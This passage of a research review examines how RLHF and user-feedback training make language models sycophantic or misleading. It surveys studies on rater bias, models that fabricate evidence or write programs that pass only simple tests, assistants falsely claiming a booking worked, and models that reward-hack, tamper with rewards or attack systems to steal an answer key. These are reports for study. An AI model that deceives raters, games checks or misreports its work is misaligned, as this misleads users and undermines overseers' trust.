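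The main theorem covers settings in which the same events always produce the same view. Suppose standard RLHF arrives at a system that is not truly the best, and the truly best system doesn't look best to the rater. Compared with the best system, the trained system must then show deceptive inflation, meaning the rater overestimates its work more, or overjustification, meaning the rater underestimates its work less, or both. This follows because how good the work looks equals its real value plus the rater's overestimates minus the rater's underestimates. The trained system looks better than the best system but is worth less, so its overestimates must be larger or its underestimates smaller. Since the result concerns what the ratings reward, it also applies to DPO.

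The researchers checked the prediction by training small simulated agents on the log examples. The agents switched from hiding errors to logging honestly exactly where the theory predicted, and in the overjustification example the results matched the theory in all but four of the tested settings. These were toy problems with an artificial rater who behaved just as the theory assumes, so the agreement confirms the algebra but does not show how often real raters meet such cases. The researchers consider their careful rater an optimistic assumption and expect real raters to do at least as badly.

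If developers knew what raters believe when they see each log, they could correct for those beliefs during training, which would solve part of the problem. In four simulated tests, standard RLHF chose the wrong behaviour every time, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same with and without hidden errors, so the ratings could determine only a blended value for the two cases. A reward that very strongly favours hiding errors fit those ratings as well as the true reward did. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

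When the ratings settle the question, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But nobody knows what human raters believe about every log, and in complex settings people don't form beliefs about every detail. The paper also considers a rater who knows exactly how the system behaves, including how often it hides errors, and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Such a rater's ratings would be right on average. The researchers call this case unrealistic, and little could be learned from the ratings if it did hold.

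## Experiments on when people prefer the less accurate answer

Training amplifies the preferences in the ratings, so the effect on users depends on how often people choose a false reply over an accurate one. Few experiments measure this directly, because doing so requires questions with known answers. Most measure something related, such as how much people like agreement or whether they stand by their own choices.

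### Agreement in existing ratings

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) analysed ratings that Anthropic had collected for training. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of the company's public data set, in which crowdworkers had marked the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used these comparisons to predict the crowdworkers' choices with a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It was right on 71.3% of pairs held back for testing, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

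With everything else equal, no single feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features. Truthfulness also helped, so a reply that agreed with a false belief gained from agreeing but lost from being untrue.

Six points is a score difference of only about 0.24 under the Bradley–Terry formula, but optimisation multiplies it. If this were the only difference between the two supplement replies and it favoured the false one, optimisation pressure of β = 5 would raise the false reply's share from 30% to 59%.

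This analysis counted replies as truthful if GPT-4 rated them so, and nobody checked them against sources. Why crowdworkers leaned towards agreement also can't be determined from the data. Some presumably shared the user's belief, while others may have known it was wrong but liked the more agreeable reply.

Evaluators' leaning towards agreement may not be the main reason that finished systems flatter people. When Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased, but the system was already sycophantic at the start. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in three open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score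 after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. In one model, OLMo 3, it raised the score on all three tests. Such mixed results would be expected if reward models favour agreement on a minority of prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found. The results also suggest that removing the bias from the ratings wouldn't by itself produce a candid system.

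### Misconceptions with a known answer

Sharma and colleagues also built a test in which one reply was false, using 266 misconceptions. About half came from a test of common false beliefs and a podcast on health myths. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. A user states each misconception and asks what the assistant thinks. One accurate reply disagreed in a single sentence, and another explained the mistake. The sycophantic reply was the one an earlier reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so it was far more polished than the falsehoods a system would usually produce. When a user believed that the sun looks yellow from space, it claimed that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white.

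The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply, which agreed with a user's misconception, above a one-sentence correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence about how much the model rewards truth, because the correction, "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", gives a user almost no information. A correction with an explanation is a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually scored it above the sycophantic reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, the reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

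Five crowdworkers without internet access then judged each pair of explained correction and sycophantic reply. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, most likely because they didn't know the facts and couldn't check them. The false reply flattered someone else, so they had no belief of their own to defend. That makes the test milder than one in which users rate replies to their own messages, but the 4,096 attempts make it harsher.

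The researchers call the data set a proof of concept and warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. Most are plainly false, such as the claim that the harmonic series converges, but a few are closer to opinions, such as "being thin is achievable for everyone".

Another experiment measured how often a reward model selects sycophantic replies. For each misconception, the researchers instructed a system to agree with it, drew 4,096 replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies kept were still sycophantic. A perfect judge, which always prefers a truthful reply if there is one, would have left about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

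### Replies that take the user's side

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels, which have no reference answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on how people rate replies that take their side. In the first, 804 people recruited online read one of four posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, the top-voted comment had said the poster was in the wrong, and GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten to follow the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Each participant scored only one kind of reply, mostly on seven-point scales.

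| Supportive reply compared with critical reply | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the system's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

People gave higher scores to the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship. They described the supportive system as objective and fair about as often as the critical one, so they apparently took its support for a neutral assessment. Their scores seem to reflect taste, though they would probably have said they were judging quality.

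However, the experiments don't show that people prefer a less accurate answer. The first used a Reddit comment as its standard of accuracy, and the second had no standard because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. The critical chatbot also had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some of those users were surely in the right, so it would have been fair for them to rate the chatbot lower. A balanced adviser would have been a better comparison.

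Each person scored a single system, so the design resembles a thumbs-up vote more than a ranking of two replies. The results also bear a little on Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. People rated supportive replies 9% higher in quality whether the conflict was imagined or real, which does not support the conjecture. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to settle it. For example, one used a single fixed reply and the other a conversation of eight rounds.

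Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, expanded to three experiments with 2,405 people. They also report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Rating data may encourage this. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related test of how far systems protect a user's self-image, reports that existing preference data sets also implicitly reward such behaviour.

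### Tone and confidence

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people preferred the supportive replies because they were friendlier. In the first experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close friend without changing the content. The friendlier voice didn't change how right participants felt. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that a more neutral delivery "made no difference". The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* adds that telling participants the reply came from an AI didn't help either.

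That conclusion is about the participants' view of the conflict, but style did somewhat affect their view of the system. The 2025 version reports that friendlier wording raised moral trust and narrowed the supportive reply's lead in moral trust and willingness to return. These effects were modest, but they would enter the reward signal if a developer trained on ratings of the system.

Confidence has a clearer link to ratings. One of the 23 features in Sharma and colleagues' analysis was an authoritative tone, which they defined as confident, commanding or forceful writing that may leave out nuance. In some versions of the analysis, this tone predicted crowdworkers' choices better than agreement with the user did. The analysis held truthfulness equal, as far as GPT-4 could judge it, so raters seem to reward confidence for its own sake. The analysis didn't test whether confidence also makes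 raters miss errors. The misconception test comes closer, because a fluent explanation of something false persuaded some raters who couldn't check it. But that test changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of fluency.

### Choices that raters don't recognise

A rater may also have no firm preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) borrowed a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and watches whether the person objects. In the best-known version, people picked the more attractive of two faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps.

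Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data set. They picked the better reply in each pair and, for half the pairs, explained their choice on a new page that showed only the chosen reply. For four of those pairs, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a reply explaining how the planet Venus, the morning star, came to be linked with Lucifer. After the swap, the page showed a reply saying that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

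The 91% overstates how many people mistook the swapped reply for the one they had chosen. Wu had AI models sort the explanations by the reply they described. In 34.5% of swaps, the explanation matched the original choice, as if the person were working from memory. Another 35.5% were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). Only 21% clearly defended the swapped reply. Some awareness of the swaps showed in 40% of participants, including nine who described the trick afterwards but hadn't objected to any swap. Some may have assumed a glitch and moved on. The experiment also differs from ordinary rating sites, which don't ask people to defend a choice while hiding the alternative.

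The experiment had no standard of accuracy, and nothing in it pushed raters towards false replies. It suggests that raters have only a weak preference in many choices between two passable replies. Wu's participants also agreed with the data set's original labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Raters this unsure add mostly noise, unless something such as a confident tone sways them all in the same direction.

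### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

To find out how much label noise matters, Wu trained reward models on the same data after reversing a random share of the labels, so that the rejected reply counted as the preferred one. Wu used two network sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and measured the reward signal as the average score difference between the preferred and rejected replies in 8,552 test pairs whose labels were left unchanged. That difference halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller network and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred reply scored higher, fell much more slowly. The figures below are for the smaller network.

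| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. If a share p of raters prefers a reply and a random share s of labels is reversed, the recorded preference becomes p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. Reversing 30% of labels turns a 60:40 preference into 54:46 and shrinks the score difference from 0.41 to 0.16. Accuracy depends only on the order of the replies, which stays the same until s reaches one half. In the last stage of RLHF, halving every score difference has the same effect as halving β, so random errors weaken the push towards both accurate and false replies.

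Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed 30% of labels again, this time choosing the pairs with the smallest score differences, and the signal almost vanished. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it largely intact. Wu infers that choice blindness would cause the more damaging errors, since people should be least sure about close calls. That is plausible, but the evidence that weak preferences are easier to overturn came from AI judges, and nobody tested it on the 50 people.

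Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-N selection and judged the selected replies with a clean reward model. With half the labels reversed, selection did no better than picking replies at random. The damaged model's own scores still rose as N grew, so a developer watching them would have seen steady improvement.

That model also scored longer replies slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.16 even when the labels were clean. When half the labels were reversed, so that the ratings carried no information, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.39. A reward model can therefore come to favour long answers even if no rater prefers them, so a long-winded system does not necessarily reflect its raters' preferences.

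The networks were small compared with commercial reward models, and the larger one withstood more errors. The data set was already noisy, as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The reversals added to the original errors, which the "clean" judge was also trained on.

AI judges used in place of people can be talked out of their choices. Wu asked 15 models to choose between replies, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. But when Wu correctly recalled a model's choice and argued that the other reply was better, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. An AI judge that gives in so readily would be a poor safeguard against someone who wants to influence its judgments for their own ends.

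### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for weak preferences in data that others had collected. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful a request was, from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for cases where one person had scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart. The typical rater did this on 56% of near-identical pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The overall PRISM rate ranges from 20% in the main table to about 55% in a wider check, depending on which pairs are counted.

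Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as considered opinion. One person gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a reworded version of it at 0. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange inconsistently. They interpreted 25 as showing no real preference, because the content gave people nothing to have a view about, and another 14 as judgements formed on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

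The researchers then asked whether inconsistent raters change a panel's verdict. PluriHarms sorts requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variation in the rater's scores within the theme by the variation expected in a random selection of that rater's scores, so a low ratio meant the rater was consistent. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers also simulated panels of five that decided by majority whether a request was harmful. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

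It is unclear whether the filter alone had that much effect. According to the paper's appendix, panels from the consistent half flipped 17 requests compared with panels from all raters, and panels from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 requests, or both counts combined, 28 out of about 150. If it combines them, removing inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of requests.

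The ratio is also an imperfect test of good judgement, because requests within a theme can differ in severity and a careful rater should score them differently. A rater who gives every request about animal cruelty 100 looks more consistent than one who scores a mild story lower than a graphic one. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Harm ratings also have no answer key to check against, so the flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not which verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

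They argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the contradictions, because people who passed attention checks contradicted themselves too. Age, education, income, race, religion and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency among 97 raters, so screening raters by background wouldn't reliably remove the inconsistent ones. Background could still affect the ratings themselves. A left-wing and a right-wing rater could each be consistent and still disagree about which political claims are harmful or true.

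### Disagreement about values

These studies may partly measure legitimate disagreement. A rater who thinks the Reddit poster behaved well hasn't made a factual mistake, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human baseline probably reflects American norms. Someone who finds a question about software weaknesses harmless may value open information more than other raters do. Filtering out the permissive raters in PluriHarms would then replace one group's values with another's. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a person who scores the same request at both 0 and 100 hasn't expressed a value. That is convincing for those pairs of scores, but it doesn't show that permissive raters as a group are wrong.

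This defence doesn't cover factual questions, such as the sun's colour, where one reply can be shown to be false. Even there, a consistent rater may be choosing on grounds other than accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. The second rater could sincerely choose the comforting false reply every time and pass any test of consistency.

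## Training experiments with well-meant ratings

Experiments on raters show which answers people approve of, but not what a model learns from that approval. To find that out, researchers have to train a model, show people its answers from before and after training, and know independently which answers are right. Wen and colleagues did this in 2024, in a study where nobody set out to reward a false answer.

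### Approval without accuracy

The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading comprehension and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. In each reading task, the model received a passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. In each programming task, the model had to write a working Python program. The researchers first trained the models to imitate good examples and then trained them with PPO.

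The three set-ups used different training rewards. For reading questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of answers with supporting arguments, made without a time limit. A more general reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter prompts and compare two systems' replies. For programming, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, the stand-in for students' judgement described earlier.

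New raters then judged answers from before and after PPO without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The researchers had hired more people but dropped those who did badly or cheated in a trial round.

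| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so its rise can't be due to the model failing on different questions. In the first set-up, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

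After PPO, 71% and 76% of raters made more errors in the two reading set-ups, and 90% did in programming. The programming result comes from only ten people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, because raters used the full three minutes on reading questions, and on programs they spent slightly longer after PPO and wrote slightly more tests.

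### What the models learned to do

The Llama model made up evidence for its wrong answers both before and after PPO. Before PPO, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. After PPO, its arguments were more consistent and their causal errors were harder to spot. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

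After PPO, wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote for them, although the model had never seen those tests. Wrong programs from before PPO typically failed the first test. In one pair, the program written after PPO passed only 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier program passed 58.3%, yet the rater recognized only the earlier one as wrong. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on tests, and they wrote the kind of simple tests that the training had rewarded programs for passing.

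If the reward depends on simple inputs, training favours programs that handle simple inputs, and raters who check simple inputs will approve those programs. This can happen without the model planning to deceive.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, so a program, for example, had to pass every test to be rewarded. People then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The misleading answers therefore came mainly from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. On reading questions, the retrained model's arguments were generally unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for explaining itself, and raters often chose "unsure". On programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

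### A detector that missed it

The researchers then tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier work at Anthropic had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe learned from the difference in internal activity between the model answering yes and answering no to a question such as whether it was a helpful AI. It scored 99.3% at telling the sleeper agent's flawed programs from sound ones, where guessing scores 50%.

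A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with PPO, even after Wen and colleagues gave it a more flexible classifier and tried many settings. They conclude that deception that developers plant can differ inherently from deception that emerges in training. A likely reason, which they didn't test, is that the sleeper agent has a switch between good and bad behaviour that a probe can find. The PPO model had no trigger, and it may write faulty programs the same way it writes sound ones, with nothing inside it that marks a program as faulty.

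### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing part of it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they reran the code for the general reading set-up, the reward rose while accuracy fell, as in the original. But the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, either A or B. The published pre-PPO model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

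Chandna and colleagues traced this to the training inputs. The code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), though the average story had about 5,000. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set were not enough to answer the question. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. Because the model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could improve only how the argument sounded.

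They then gave the full story to both and switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. The new model or the new instructions must explain why the decline disappeared, but the researchers lacked the computing budget to find out which.

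Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories still face this limit. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long sources.

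The second argument has some force, since a rater judging a claim about a supplement rarely has the trial record available. But the paper had described a standard pipeline and mentioned neither choice. The reading experiment shows only that a model learns to sound right when it can't know the answer and is trained by a judge that can't check it, which is narrower than its title suggests.

The programming result stands up better. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat the human study, so their experiment doesn't show whether people find the model's wrong answers, which are 28% of the total, more convincing than before.

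### When the model has the facts

A shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of missing information. The paper studies bullshit as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it, as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In the main test, a shopper asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The shopper sees only the prices, while the assistant has the product data. The researchers controlled the data on the cheapest of three products and checked what the assistant claimed about it.

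They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. These are the figures for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| The assistant's data on the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the assistant's data supported 73% of its positive claims before RLHF and 39% after. A shopper who ignored the assistant and assumed every product had the feature would have been right a third of the time. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the trained assistant's replies received the top satisfaction rating, which the researchers report as an increase of 48%.

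The bottom row matters most for the dispute over the reading experiment. The assistant had been told that the feature was missing, so it had the information to answer truthfully. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to ask the model how likely each claim was to be true. RLHF seemed to weaken the link between these estimates and what the assistant told shoppers more than it worsened the estimates.

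They summarise this link in a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement when asked directly and whether it asserts the statement to the user. At 0, claims follow the model's estimates exactly (or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would), and at 1 they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The index doesn't distinguish indifference from salesmanship, however. In the table above, positive claims rise from 40% to 83% of all cases, and a model that says yes to nearly everything will show a weak correlation with any estimate.

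The researchers also counted subtler faults, including paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping test, more than any other fault they counted. After RLHF, it also reduced the value of what shoppers chose by nearly twice as much as before, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed.

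These categories are less reliable than the yes-or-no claims. An AI judge assigned them, and people who labelled the same texts agreed with one another little more than by chance. The judge matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of the people agreed. The rises were much smaller outside the shopping test, at 8% to 10% on general advice and 4% to 10% on political questions.

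Prompting can also produce the effect without further training. When Liang and colleagues told several commercial models to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, all four forms of bullshit became more common. Unsupported claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Training on thumbs-up votes

A model usually has little information about paid raters, but it may have a lot about a user who votes on its replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the possible effects of training on such votes. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study, later co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment.

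The researchers began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on those votes using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs examples labelled good or bad but no comparisons between them. The rounds continued until user satisfaction stopped rising.

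| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about an error that the user couldn't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
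| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in another model family, Gemma 2, in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user rewarded these replies. This is least realistic in therapy, where many people value being told hard truths, so the researchers made most of the therapy users sensible. The background text for each conversation implied that the user was either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harm with those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares. It also persisted when the text didn't describe these users as gullible.

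The preferences of the other 98% of users don't protect vulnerable users, because the formulas for amplification apply to each prompt separately and the user's background is part of the prompt. If the harmful reply has a positive reward gap in conversations with vulnerable users, it becomes more common in those conversations.

Standard tests largely failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often didn't move even when every training user had rewarded harmful behaviour, and when only 2% had, the therapy model was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. The tests use general questions, which don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

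Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. The first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, the therapy model remained harmful, but its scores on the public tests improved, so it looked safer than it was. The second used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped falsely claiming success and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

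The researchers also had a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied, although its training had never involved written reasoning. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a developer who relied on it would see mostly kind intentions. The researchers warn that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its reply.

### Are simulated users a fair stand-in?

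The simulated users were themselves language models, mostly another copy of Llama 3, with instructions about what to reward. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some real people approve of such replies, but not how many would. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because its users enjoy every harmful choice.

The booking setting is the most convincing of the four, since it doesn't depend on gullible users. Anyone who can't see the error will be pleased to hear that the booking went through. But a real traveller would eventually discover there was no ticket, and might complain. The researchers trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges. With up to ten, the training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly.

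How far the 2% result carries over depends on how easily a model can recognise the vulnerable users. As a rough illustration, if vulnerable users always chose the harmful reply over a sound one and other users chose it 5% of the time, training would favour the harmful reply among users who show some cue only if at least 47% of them were vulnerable. Even if every vulnerable user showed the cue, no more than about 2.3% of other users could show it. Background text written to signal gullibility or independence could easily meet this condition. A single message from a real person often couldn't, though a chatbot that remembers months of conversation has more evidence to use.

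Real votes are also noisier than simulated ones, and a developer would normally combine them with other signals. Both would weaken the effect. But real users have weaknesses that nobody thought to simulate, and a company could train on far more conversations than the 128,000 starting points in this study.

Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' results as supporting evidence from real people. They reasoned that paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model knows nothing about the individual rater and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. The later critique weakens the support from the reading results more than the support from the programming result.

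### Whether a bad habit spreads

A model that learns to flatter in one kind of conversation might behave worse elsewhere. In the thumbs-up experiments, harmful behaviour consistently carried over to related situations and often to other settings, although public tests detected little of it. Other researchers have asked whether small faults lead to much more serious ones.

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained models on a sequence of tasks that began with flattery, and looked for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that scores it. According to Williams and colleagues, tampering appeared only in very rare cases, after a carefully constructed sequence. Wen and colleagues add that the researchers designed the rewards to be exploitable. The study is evidence that flattery can lead to tampering, but weak evidence that it usually does.

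In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stronger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. MacDiarmid's team gave models knowledge of such tricks, then trained them on coding tasks where the tricks worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

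Anthropic's models and training tasks aren't public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, they described the tricks in the prompt but asked the model not to use them, and all four models learned to cheat under most settings. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents describing the tricks, and only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

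Cheating was easy to reproduce, but the wider misbehaviour it led to depended on the model and the details of its training. In the first version's most severe runs, the average misbehaviour rate across the tests was 4% to 6%. One run of the second version reached 12.8%, largely because the model framed a colleague 65% of the time in a single test. In the two larger models, the documents alone raised the rate before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic hadn't found. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, the largest model misbehaved less than it had at the start.

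A more recent Anthropic study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), used a much larger model, the size of the company's Opus line. The researchers trained it on 80 of Anthropic's real training tasks that the company knew were open to cheating. They think a normal run might plausibly produce a similar model if nobody worked to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

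The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers say ordinary tests of its behaviour would hardly reveal the problem. They found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the task. They tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent real incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

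The 2025 and 2026 studies used tasks with exploitable scoring, and in the coding experiments a trick that worked could earn the reward every time. People's approval is less consistent, and a preference for agreeable answers is a much milder fault than a broken test. Qi and colleagues' model shows how far a large system can go once it has been trained to satisfy whatever is grading it, but not that ordinary ratings, which modestly favour pleasing answers, would teach a system the same thing.

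## Training experiments in which the reward is persuasion

The experiments so far mostly rewarded approval from people or models whose job was to judge the answer. A developer can instead reward a system for its effect on the listener, such as a changed opinion, a sale or a vote. Accuracy then affects the score only where it affects the listener's reaction.

Suppose the seller of the cold supplement trains a sales assistant this way. A customer who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the supplement works, and ends up thinking 70%, gives the assistant

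reward = belief afterwards − belief beforehand = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The reward is 0.5 whether the assistant described a real trial or made one up. More careful measurement wouldn't correct this, because the seller already measures exactly what they want. Training still follows the reward gap, which is now the average change in belief from false claims minus the average change from accurate ones.

False claims can be expected to do well when listeners can't check them, because an assistant that makes things up can use every claim the trial record supports as well as any it invents. Its best message is therefore at least as persuasive as the best honest one. If no trial supports a supplement, an honest assistant soon runs out of arguments for it. But listeners who catch a lie may stop listening, and when the facts favour the persuader, an accurate argument may work just as well.

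An evaluator who wanted a system to do social engineering, such as getting people to reveal information or grant access, would use this kind of reward, because a message would score well whenever its target complied. None of the experiments below trained a system to do that. They rewarded changes of opinion, sales, votes, likes and guilty verdicts, and none gave extra reward for lying.

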